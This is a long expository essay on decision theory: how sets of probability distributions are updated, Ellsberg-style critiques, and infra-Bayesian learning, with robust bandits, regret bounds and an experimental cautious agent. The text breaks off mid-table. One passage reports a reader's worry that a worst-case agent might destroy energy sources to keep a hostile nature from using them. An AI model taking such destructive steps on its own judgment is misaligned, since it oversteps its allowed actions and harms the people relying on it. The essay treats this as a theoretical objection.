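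Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed this in 1971, and Jaynes's die gives a simple version of their argument. Before any evidence, the maximum entropy forecast gives "three or four" a probability of 1/3. Someone then learns the die's average. Any average other than 3.5 lowers the probability; an average of 4.5, for example, lowers it to 0.280. But a Bayesian's present probability must equal the probability they expect, on average, to hold later. A Bayesian could therefore follow the maximum entropy rule only if they were already certain that the die's average would be 3.5.

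Seidenfeld developed the objection further in the 1980s, and Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example. A soldier called Judy Benjamin has landed somewhere on a map divided equally into Red and Blue territory, each of which is divided equally into a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of one quarter. She then hears by radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in its headquarters area. The message doesn't seem to bear on whether she is in Red or Blue territory, yet maximising entropy raises the probability of Blue from 50% to 53.3%. Any odds other than even would also raise it.

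The game against nature explains the shift. Judy is easier to locate in Red territory, where one area is three times as likely as the other, so nature gains by placing her in Blue more often. If she kept the probability of Blue at 50%, her expected log loss would be 1.386 nats in Blue territory and 1.255 in Red. At 53.3%, it is 1.323 nats in either territory. She raises the probability as a hedge, not because the message implies that Blue is more likely. If she had to forecast only the territory, not the area within it, the same game would leave her at 50%.

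The game can also start before the message arrives, when any message is possible. Judy is hardest to locate under even odds, so nature chooses a distribution in which the message is certain to report them. This is the strange certainty that Friedman and Shimony found. Announcing the maximum entropy forecast after each message is still an optimal plan, because no other message can give her a higher expected loss than even odds. But nature's distribution gives those other messages zero probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to them. The forecasts make sense as parts of a cautious plan, but updating a single distribution over messages and places can't produce them all.

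### The infra-Bayesian update

Updating every distribution discards two kinds of information. The first is how likely the clue was under each distribution. If one gave the clue a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, the two count equally once Bayes' rule has rescaled each to sum to one. The second is how the doctor's plan would have turned out at the other address.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions and is judged by its worst member. Its update after an observation keeps both kinds of information and works as follows.

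1. For each distribution, keep the probabilities of the outcomes that agree with the observation, without rescaling them.
2. Attach a number: the expected loss that the plan would have incurred on the branches that did not occur.
3. Choose the act for which the greatest total, over all the distributions, is smallest.

Suppose the patient lives in the north, and the doctor would have said 1/3 for a southerner. Let a be the probability that a patient lives in the north and has tuberculosis, and b the probability that a patient lives in the north and has flu. Here a can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and b anything from 0 to 2/3. The total loss from a forecast of q is

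a(1 − q)² + bq² + (1/3 − a) × 4/9 + (2/3 − b) × 1/9.

The last two terms are the attached number. The table shows the total for four distributions.

| Who lives in the north | a | b | Attached number | Total if q = 1/3 | Total if q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Half of each group | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.236 |
| Only tuberculosis patients | 1/3 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.157 |
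| Only flu patients | 0 | 2/3 | 0.148 | 0.222 | 0.315 |

A forecast of 1/3 has a total of 2/9 under every distribution. Any higher forecast does worse if only flu patients live in the north, and any lower one does worse if only tuberculosis patients live there. The update therefore restores the planned forecast. It always agrees with the plan because the total is the expected loss of the whole plan before the observation.

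Without the attached number, the doctor may have no reason to prefer one forecast over another. Suppose the doctor counts gains, scoring 1 minus the squared error, and omits the number. Nature can then choose a distribution in which nobody lives in the north, which makes both a and b zero. Every forecast therefore scores zero in the worst case.

Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, traces the rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. They stated it in terms of preferences between acts, and compared acts after an observation by fixing one outcome for all the branches that did not occur. If that outcome is the best possible one, then for certain kinds of sets the rule amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave the observation the greatest probability and applying Bayes' rule to those. This maximum likelihood rule also gives the doctor 1/3, but for the odd reason that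 it keeps only distributions in which every patient lives in the north.

### What the update costs

An ordinary Bayesian can update before knowing what decision the result will be used for. The infra-Bayesian update requires the loss function from the start, because the attached number is an expected loss. A doctor who had updated for squared error would have to recalculate that number if the task changed to choosing a treatment.

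The update also depends on what the doctor would have forecast for a patient at the other address. Suppose the doctor would carelessly have given a southern patient a 90% chance of tuberculosis. The patient turns out to live in the north, so the doctor never gives that forecast, but the cautious forecast for the northern patient is now 90% as well. If the two forecasts differ, nature can choose a connection between address and disease that gives each group of patients the less suitable forecast. Saying 90% for everyone has an expected loss of 0.543. Saying 1/3 in the north and 90% in the south could have an expected loss of 0.688, if all tuberculosis patients live in the north and everyone else lives in the south.

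A doctor who plans well never faces this problem, and the rule is correct if the aim is to limit the loss of the whole plan. But it is hard to accept as an account of what to believe about the patient in the room, because the doctor has learned nothing that supports 90% and would choose it only to match a forecast they will never make.

### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a broader objection of this kind in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They argued that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as refusing free information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect decisions. They explain the choices instead as a misapplied habit.

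Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a person prefers a $100 bet on "black or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, to the same bet on "red or yellow", and holds the first bet. Before the payout, someone offers to reveal whether the ball drawn is yellow and, if it isn't, to let the person swap black for red. If the person updates every distribution they consider possible on learning that the ball isn't yellow, red has a chance of at least 1/3 and black may have no chance at all, so they swap. The swap in effect gives them the bet on "red or yellow", which they liked less. If they care only about expected money and foresee the swap, they will pay up to $33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

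They could keep to the plan and refuse to swap. But someone who heard the same news and would not have won a prize on yellow would choose red. The two people face the same choice, and they choose differently only because one of them would have won if the ball had been yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concluded that the sets in this literature lack a useful notion of updating and so have little in common with what economists usually mean by beliefs.

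Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that refusing information reflects a trade-off. Information still has value to someone averse to ambiguity, but so does commitment, and learning it can undo a commitment. The doctor's case supports this reply, because a doctor who could commit to saying 1/3 would lose nothing by learning the address and would gain if the clue later proved useful.

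Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, had already shown that a person can make Ellsberg's choices and still be dynamically consistent. Under their rules, the person applies Bayes' rule to only part of the set, and which part depends on the person's preferences, the observation, the available acts and the act already chosen. For the doctor, it would be enough to keep the distribution in which address and disease are unrelated. This answers the objection about inconsistency but not the one about beliefs, because the distributions the person keeps depend on a past choice as well as on evidence.

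The critics and defenders disagree about consequentialism, the principle that branches which did not occur should not influence what one does next. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, explain that people who are averse to ambiguity must generally give up either this principle or dynamic consistency. They asked participants to bet on a variant of Ellsberg's three-colour urn both before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both principles, as expected-utility theory predicts.

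For a decision like the doctor's, giving up consequentialism seems the smaller sacrifice, because the doctor can prove in advance that following the plan limits the loss to 2/9. The case for giving it up is weaker when nobody made a plan or the old plan was bad. The replies also don't refute Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point about beliefs, which is that a forecast that depends on what would have happened elsewhere is part of a policy, whatever it is called.

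### Other ways to update a set

Some researchers prefer to keep consequentialism. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* supplies axioms for updating every distribution in the set, the rule that moved the doctor to 1/2. Besides causing dilation, this rule can't learn anything without prior information, however strong the data, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows. For example, if the set includes every possible prior for a coin's bias, some priors give so much weight to tails that a thousand heads hardly change them. The paper also compares the rule with two alternatives, and finds that the same observation can widen the range of probabilities under one and narrow it under the other. It attributes such results to a clash between each rule's assumptions and the imprecision that the sets allow, so a statistician has to judge which rule suits the problem.

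Hill (2019, *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*) tries to avoid the difficulty with complete ignorance by adding degrees of confidence. When new information conflicts with old beliefs, a person keeps the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and gives up the others. The maximum likelihood rule and updating every distribution are both special cases of this approach.

Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, study signals that could have come from several sources, which is close to the doctor's situation. Their main axiom says that if an uncertain act is more likely to be better than a certain one under every possible source, the person must prefer the uncertain act. This gives the doctor little help, because an address of wholly unknown relevance is compatible with sources that disagree about everything.

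Lim and Park's 2026 proposal to update the least favourable prior works better here. In the early game, nature chooses a prior under which address and disease are unrelated, so conditioning on either address gives 1/3. The doctor still has to know the loss but no longer has to keep the whole set of priors.

In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025, latest version November 2026), Caprio, Chen and colleagues study repeated updating of a set of distributions. They consider rules under which enlarging the set never shrinks the result. If such a rule is also suitably continuous, there are a smallest and a largest set between two fixed bounds that updating leaves unchanged. Under stronger conditions, every starting set leads to the same limit, but that limit need not be informative. The doctor who updates every distribution reaches the range from 0 to 1 after a single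 address, and further clues of unknown relevance will never narrow it.

The situation changes when the doctor sees a series of patients and eventually learns their diagnoses, because the doctor can then find out whether address helps predict them. Grünwald and Halpern compare ignoring a clue with learning about it from a uniform prior. In their example, the event has a chance of one half, a false alarm carries a loss of 1.4 and a missed event a loss of 1. After four past cases, the learner loses about 0.07 more per guess than someone who ignores the clue if the clue is irrelevant, but 0.5 less if it matches the event perfectly. Permanently ignoring the address would therefore protect the doctor from a small loss but risk a much larger one.

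## Repeated choices when no hypothesis is exactly true: infra-Bayesianism

Over a long series of choices, such as the doctor's forecasts for many patients, a learner can rely largely on evidence instead of the caution used in a single choice. Bayesian learners have strong guarantees about learning from evidence in this way, but only if one of their hypotheses is exactly true. Infra-Bayesianism, whose update rule restored the doctor's original plan, is meant for learners who can't count on that. It keeps ordinary prior weights across hypotheses, but each hypothesis may describe only part of the world and let a hostile nature choose the rest.

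### What a Bayesian learner's guarantee requires

Suppose a forecaster gives the true hypothesis a starting weight of w. The forecaster's probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted average over all the hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability under the true one. Under log loss, the forecaster therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start, however long the sequence.

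This argument relies on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, w is zero and the limit on the excess loss becomes infinite.

For example, suppose a bettor believes that a machine shows heads with a fixed chance of either 1/4 or 3/4, and gives the two equal weight. In each round the bettor stakes $1 at even odds on the likelier result, or on heads if the two are equally likely. But the owner has programmed the machine to make the same calculation and show the opposite side. The bettor starts with heads, and the machine shows tails. The bettor now puts the chance of heads at 3/8 and bets on tails, and the machine shows heads. After one tails and one heads, the bettor's weights are equal again, so the cycle repeats.

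The bettor loses every round against a machine that alternates between heads and tails. Their forecasts have an average log loss of 1.21 bits per round, more than the 1 bit they would get by always forecasting 50%. Yet after every tail they expect to gain 25 cents on the next bet.

Adding "the results alternate" to the list of hypotheses would let the forecaster learn to predict this machine, but the owner could reprogram it to show results that a forecaster using the longer list would predict badly. For any prior whose forecasts a computer can calculate, a slightly longer program can calculate the same forecasts and always show the result that is less likely under the prior. The forecaster then loses at least 1 bit in every round. If the prior gave this program any positive weight w, the total loss could never exceed log₂(1/w) bits, so the prior must give it zero weight.

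### A world larger than the learner

Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that any agent acting in the real world lacks realizability, meaning that no hypothesis it can use describes its environment exactly. (Vanessa is Vanessa Kosoy, and Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy about the posts, names the co-author as Alex Appel.) An agent lacks realizability whenever predicting its environment exactly takes more computation than it has. Predicting the real world exactly always takes more than the agent has, because the world contains the agent and may contain other agents that are more complex still. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states.

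Two learners of equal ability can also cause the problem for each other. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes Alice and Bob playing a repeated game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside the class. If Bob uses one that does, Alice faces an opponent she had ruled out. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that contains its own successful learners, and it remains open in general.

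Bayesians often do well with models that are only roughly right, but it is hard to prove how well they will do. One established approach assumes nothing about the environment and only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak note that this works for short lists. But when the learner sees only the results of its own choices, the bound on its shortfall grows with the square root of the list's length, and for many infinite lists no useful guarantee is possible.

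### Hypotheses that leave something open

Diffractor and Vanessa propose assuming only that the environment has some simple properties the learner can detect and exploit, rather than assuming a complete description of it. One of their example hypotheses is that every other bit in a sequence is 0. This leaves the remaining bits unspecified, so the hypothesis corresponds to the credal set of all distributions over sequences with this property. It can be exactly true even if no computer could predict the remaining bits.

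*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a more practical example. Physics and engineering limit how a car can move in the next second, but the driver decides whether to press the pedal. A partial hypothesis can specify the limits on acceleration and leave the driver's choices open, whereas a complete one would have to include the driver's mind.

The learner gives each hypothesis Hᵢ a prior weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one. A policy π is a rule for choosing acts in the light of what the learner has seen so far. With u for utility, its value is

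V(π) = Σ wᵢ × (min over P in Hᵢ of E_P[u], when the learner follows π).

The learner thus finds the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these values. The average is ordinary expected utility if every hypothesis contains a single distribution, and maxmin expected utility if there is only one hypothesis.

The Game of Drawers shows the effect of averaging. A maxmin player who knew nothing about the boxes took drawer A, which usually loses $1,000, because it was slightly better in Box 1. Now suppose the player gives some weight to the hypothesis that the boxes are equally likely, and weight w to the hypothesis that either box is possible, with no probabilities assigned to them.

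| | Boxes equally likely | Either box, no odds | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 4 | 3 | 4 − w |
| Drawer B | 6 | 2 | 6 − 4w |

Drawer A is the better choice only if 4 − w is greater than 6 − 4w, which means w is above 2/3. A player who gives the no-odds hypothesis substantial weight, but less than 2/3, chooses drawer B.

For a single choice, however, this adds nothing to the theory of credal sets, because the mixture is equivalent to one credal set in which the chance of Box 1 lies between (1 − w)/2 and (1 + w)/2. When w is 2/3, the upper end is 5/6, which is also the probability at which an expected-utility maximiser would switch to drawer A. Choosing w is as hard as choosing the width of a credal set. Separate hypotheses become useful when the player has many choices to make, because the player can then learn from experience that some of them are false.

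### A meteor that might strike

Someone who always prepared for the worst might never do anything useful, since disaster is always possible. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Diffractor and Vanessa's post, using the example of a gambler who is learning which slot machine pays best while a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment. The reader wanted the gambler to be able to ignore the meteor.

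The reply was that an infra-Bayesian gambler usually does. Suppose the gambler gives 95% weight to the hypothesis that the machines will behave normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor strike. If the meteor makes every act equally bad, the second hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of each policy, so it can't affect the choice. A meteor that brought everlasting bliss whatever the gambler did wouldn't affect the choice either.

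The reader answered that a meteor might not make all acts equal, because some, such as saying goodbye, are still worth doing before it hits. Suppose saying goodbye is worth 1 either way, while an evening's gambling is worth 10 without a meteor and 0 with one. A person with a single credal set that includes certainty of a strike will say goodbye, because its worst case is 1 and gambling's is 0. With the weights above, gambling is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and saying goodbye is better only if the meteor hypothesis has a weight above 90%. The meteor hypothesis may still prompt precautions that take little effort, such as calling one's parents.

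Another reader asked why anyone should choose policies by their worst case when the worst case is having a stroke within seconds. Kosoy replied that a hypothesis can include an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and that the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. Infra-Bayesianism therefore assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

These replies don't cover every strange hypothesis. One commenter feared that the agent would destroy sources of energy so that nature couldn't use them against it. If the agent gives weight to a world in which the possible harm grows with the available energy, that hypothesis still affects its choice. The agent leaves the energy alone only if destroying it would waste more in a normal world than it would save in the hostile one, after multiplying each amount by the weight on that world. The agent might also consider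 many hypotheses of the form "disaster follows unless you perform exactly these acts", each with a different list of acts, and it would then tend to obey the one with the greatest weight. An ordinary Bayesian with such hypotheses has the same problem, so infra-Bayesianism limits pessimism only as well as its prior does.

### The robust bandit

To study learning in this setting, Kosoy adapted a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. In the robust version, the learner knows a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. One hypothesis, h\*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Each round has four steps.

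1. The learner chooses an arm x.
2. Nature chooses any distribution from h\*(x), the set that the true hypothesis assigns to x.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution.
4. The learner receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

Nature may choose differently each time and may respond to everything that has happened so far, including the learner's current choice of arm. The learner can randomise by treating each lottery over arms as a separate arm, so that nature sees the probabilities but not which arm the lottery selects.

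*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of trips by residents and the average traffic on the third road are stable, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. If a light is red for r minutes and green for g minutes, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(g + r) and then waits r/2 minutes on average, so the expected wait is r²/(2(g + r)) minutes.

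Suppose the residents' traffic is 1 unit, the crossing traffic is 0.1, and each light must last between one and three minutes. A planner who expects everyone to go to the beach can reduce the total wait to 0.24, but the wait will be 1.22 if everyone goes to the cinema instead. The cautious planner gives the residents one minute of red and 1.45 minutes of green on both routes. The total wait is then 0.29 however the residents divide, so this setting is an equalizer. A planner who doesn't know the two traffic averages has to learn them but never has to predict the split.

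For a hypothesis h, the guaranteed value of an arm x is the lowest expected reward that h allows it,

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected reward,

and V_h is the guaranteed value of the best arm. Writing V\* for this value under the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T × V\* − expected total reward.

The benchmark is someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what nature will do within it. In the traffic example, this person knows both averages but still has to guard against every split. The benchmark for the forecaster of the fair or two-headed coin was similar: someone who knew which coin it was but not how it would land. Regret here can be negative, because nature's choices may be less harmful than the worst case.

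### Optimistic about the hypothesis, pessimistic within it

Kosoy's learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that the evidence hasn't yet ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value V_h, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results allow it to shorten the list substantially, and then picks again. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis holds, but it assumes the worst about what nature will do under that hypothesis.

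For example, suppose a baker buys flour each day from one of two mills and scores its quality from 0 to 1. One hypothesis is that the old mill's flour averages at least 0.7, whatever the new mill delivers. The other is that the new mill's flour averages at least 0.6, whatever the old mill delivers. The baker starts with the old mill because 0.7 is the better guarantee. If its flour keeps averaging 0.7, the baker has no regret, even if the hypothesis is false and the mill will deliver bad flour some day. If the flour falls short by more than bad luck can explain, the baker rules out the hypothesis and switches to the new mill.

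The baker can lose only a limited amount before switching. Over T days, the change in the total score due to luck is on the order of √T. Over 10,000 days, for example, the standard deviation is at most 50. If the baker switches once the score falls 150 below the expected total the hypothesis guarantees, the baker is unlikely to reject a true hypothesis, and a false one leaves the score about 150 short of the guaranteed 7,000. This is why regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

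Optimism is useful here because a learner that acts on an optimistic hypothesis either receives what the hypothesis guarantees or gets evidence against it. A learner that started from the most pessimistic hypothesis might never discover that a better guarantee was available.

However, the guarantee does not ensure that the baker finds the better mill. Suppose the old mill delivers 0.7 and the new mill would always have delivered 0.9. The baker stays with the old mill forever, losing 0.2 a day compared with the better choice, yet has no regret by this definition. Kosoy accepts this as a consequence of assuming so little. Adding the hypothesis that the new mill averages at least 0.9 would solve the problem, because the baker would then try the new mill first. As Appel and Kosoy point out, a learner with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best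 guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

The baker's case also qualifies Kosoy's remark about the unknowable. A few purchases would have revealed the new mill's quality. The baker treated it as unknowable only because no hypothesis on the list included a guarantee about it that was worth testing.

### Why assume the worst and not the best?

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised the posts for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that the theory needs worst-case reasoning. Shah suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory were adjusted to match. Perhaps all that matters is to avoid averaging over what one can't predict.

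One of the theory's applications supports this suspicion. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A near-perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. To model the predictor, Diffractor and Kosoy use a hypothesis with one environment for each possible prediction, and pretend that a wrong prediction gives the agent infinite reward. A hostile nature minimises the agent's reward, so it always chooses the environment in which the prediction is right. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. The original version of this trick works only for agents who don't randomise. Shah asked whether a friendly nature would work equally well if a wrong prediction brought an infinite loss, and Kosoy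 agreed that it would.

Kosoy defends worst-case reasoning because it provides guarantees. If the agent can learn the hypotheses on its list, and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run the agent gets at least the utility guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning provides no comparable guarantee. Kosoy also mentions an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can be expressed as the worst case of some suitable hypothesis. For example, minimising the greatest regret is a case of the same rule if hypotheses may depend on the utility function.

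The baker's problem shows that Kosoy is right about learning. Both hypotheses allow either mill to deliver perfect flour, so a baker who judged each mill by its best case would rate them equally at 1. Bad flour from the new mill wouldn't contradict the first hypothesis, which places no constraint on that mill, so the baker could keep buying it and never have a reason to stop. Test results can refute a guaranteed minimum of 0.7 but not a possible maximum of 1. The predictor trick works in both directions because it only excludes wrong predictions and involves no learning.

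Shah also worried that a credal set chosen for its guarantees might reflect only an aversion to risk, when it ought to reflect reality. The same worry arose for maxmin expected utility. Suppose the even bits of a sequence come from a fair coin and the odd bits from a person who seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A cautious bettor might place a small bet on 1, but one who treated the odd bits as wholly unpredictable would never bet on them. Kosoy answered that an ordinary credal set does represent a belief about reality, namely that the true distribution lies inside it. Another reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses, including one in which the odd bits are partly predictable. The agent would then probably bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

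This separates evidence from attitude better than Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, which combines both in a single set derived from a person's choices. Here each set is a claim that can be true or false, and the weights represent the learner's opinions.

### How quickly regret grows

Unlike the baker, who had only two hypotheses, the traffic planner has infinitely many, one for each pair of traffic averages. Kosoy's main theorem covers such problems, in which each hypothesis fixes linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. It shows that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. This limit on the average regret per round therefore roughly halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. No learner can improve on √T in general, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known. If there is a clear gap between the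 hypotheses, in a sense Kosoy defines, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

The theorem's constant depends on the geometry of the hypotheses. Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1 and, under one hypothesis, the average outcome lies on a horizontal line. If the line passes through the centre, nature can choose any point on it up to 1 unit to either side, and moving the line by 0.01 barely changes this. If the line touches the top of the disc, nature can choose only that point, but lowering the line by 0.01 lets nature choose points up to 0.14 to either side. A tiny error about the hypothesis then causes a much larger error about the worst case. Kosoy measures how close the hypotheses come to this tangent case and proves that every bound of this type must depend on some such measure.

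Replacing equations with inequalities can make learning far slower. Kosoy gives a family of hypotheses, each requiring only that the average outcome lie on one side of a boundary. With D dimensions, regret can grow at least as fast as T raised to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). This is T^0.8 for 11 dimensions and T^0.9 for 21, so the average regret falls very slowly. This is a serious limitation, since "at least this good" is a natural form for a partial hypothesis. The baker's inequalities caused no trouble because there were only two of them.

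Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions. For linear problems, they reduced the regret's dependence on the number of dimensions Z from Z² to Z. They also covered episodic reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions change its situation and the learning is divided into separate episodes. The true hypothesis then specifies a credal set for what may follow each action in each situation. With S situations, A actions and episodes of H steps, their bound on regret over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). A hundredfold increase in episodes multiplies the earlier bound by about 22 and the new one by 10.

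Their method includes a forecaster that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from it. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This prevents any bettor from winning forever, so the forecasts can't stray for long from any true hypothesis. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's reward forecasts are too high. To see why this bettor is needed, suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but still too high.

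Appel and Kosoy justify their choice of benchmark by citing a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. That result doesn't apply to their weaker benchmark. But all these bounds concern separate rounds or episodes, in which a bad choice can't permanently reduce what the learner can guarantee later.

### The cost of computing the cautious choice

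A learner with low regret may still need an impossible amount of computation. This matters more here than in most of learning theory, because limited computation was a main reason for giving up realizability. Neither Kosoy's thesis nor Appel and Kosoy's work provides a fast algorithm.

Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper provides one for a special class of linear problems, in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball (a disc, in two dimensions), the reward is linear, and the hypotheses consist of linear equations. Based on what it has seen, the learner maintains an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arm and average outcome that it currently treats as possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. When an average outcome falls outside, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include that outcome. An ellipsoid that is still too small leaves out some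 of nature's options and makes the worst cases look better than they are, so the learner is optimistic in the way the theory requires.

In a simple version, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds before looking at the average. Each stretch enlarges the ellipsoid by a substantial factor, so only a few blocks lead to a stretch, and each of these adds about n to the regret. Each remaining block adds about √n, for a total of about T/√n. The two contributions balance when n is T^(2/3), which makes the regret about T^(2/3) as well. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given the researchers' notes, improved this to √T. The better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

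| | Problem | Growth of regret | Fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear | Z²√T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear | Z√T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Reinforcement learning in episodes | H√(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear, with arms and outcomes in balls | √T | Yes |

(The table leaves out logarithms and several constants.)

Small changes to this class make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. This happens if the arms form a shape with many flat faces instead of a ball, or if the equations depend on the arm in a slightly more complicated way. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is hard.

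The problem is also NP-hard when the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results. This case includes some of the most natural partial hypotheses, such as "the average of this die is 4.5", when the list of results is long. With only a few arms, an older algorithm for adversarial bandits keeps regret low with little computation. For large problems, Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other kinds of hypothesis allow fast learning, and whether their techniques extend to reinforcement learning.

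## An experiment with hidden traps: what caution costs and saves

In May 2026, researchers published the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. They tested it on small problems in which one choice doesn't change the situation for the next. Caution protected the agent from large losses in some of these problems but substantially reduced its rewards in others, and a short calculation explains the difference.

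The agent's beliefs are a finite list of entries, each a probability measure with an attached number like the one that restored the doctor's planned forecast. To express ordinary uncertainty, the designers can combine entries into a weighted mixture, which the agent averages over. To express ambiguity, they can use an unweighted union, of which the agent considers only the worst member. Before each choice, the agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of every candidate policy and follows the one with the highest. It then applies the infra-Bayesian update to each entry. The list can stay short because only the corners of a set of measures matter for the worst case.

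When given a single entry with an ordinary prior, the agent made the same choices as a standard Bayesian in four test problems. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, it took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when the accuracy was lower. This is the best policy in each case.

### Two arms whose chances keep changing

In the main test of ambiguity, each of two arms gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. A process unknown to the agent sets new values within these ranges before every round. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2 and is sure of an average reward of at least 0.4.

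The experiment compared the cautious agent with Bayesians who were certain of one extreme combination of chances. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 pays with chance 0.7 and arm 2 with chance 0.4 always pulls arm 1. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, this Bayesian has a regret of 0.5 per round compared with pulling the better arm. The cautious agent's regret is never more than 0.3.

But a sensible Bayesian wouldn't start out certain of an extreme combination. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also choose arm 2, whose average chance is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for arm 1. The test therefore shows that the ranges alone don't determine a prior and that a badly chosen prior can do harm, but not that a set works better than a reasonable prior.

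The cautious agent doesn't minimize worst-case regret either. Randomly choosing arm 2 with probability 5/8 would limit expected regret to 0.19 per round, as long as nature couldn't see the draw. The infra-Bayesian agent rejects this strategy because it guarantees an average reward of only 0.36.

If arm 1 paid 70% of the time for a thousand rounds and arm 2 only 40%, the agent would still pull arm 2. The researchers defend this by pointing out that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chance of paying once the agent switched. Unlike the baker with two mills, the agent can't learn, because it has only one hypothesis. It would try arm 1 if it gave a weight of more than one third to the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays with a chance of at least 0.6.

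In the worst case, the agent's regret is 0.3 per round, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the bounds for robust bandits grow only with the square root of that number. But Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against the guaranteed value of 0.4, and by that benchmark the agent has none. They note that related models usually compare the learner with the best action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight.

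### A better-paying arm that may be a trap

In another test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often occasionally causes a loss of 1,000, so the agent should avoid that arm.

All the agents start with even odds on which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the cautious agent judges each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world. A greedy Bayesian pulls the arm with the highest expected reward on the next pull. A Thompson-sampling Bayesian draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and pulls the arm that would be best if it were true.

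| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cautious | None | 4.5% | 9.6 | 126 |
| 99% | Greedy | 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 | 126 |
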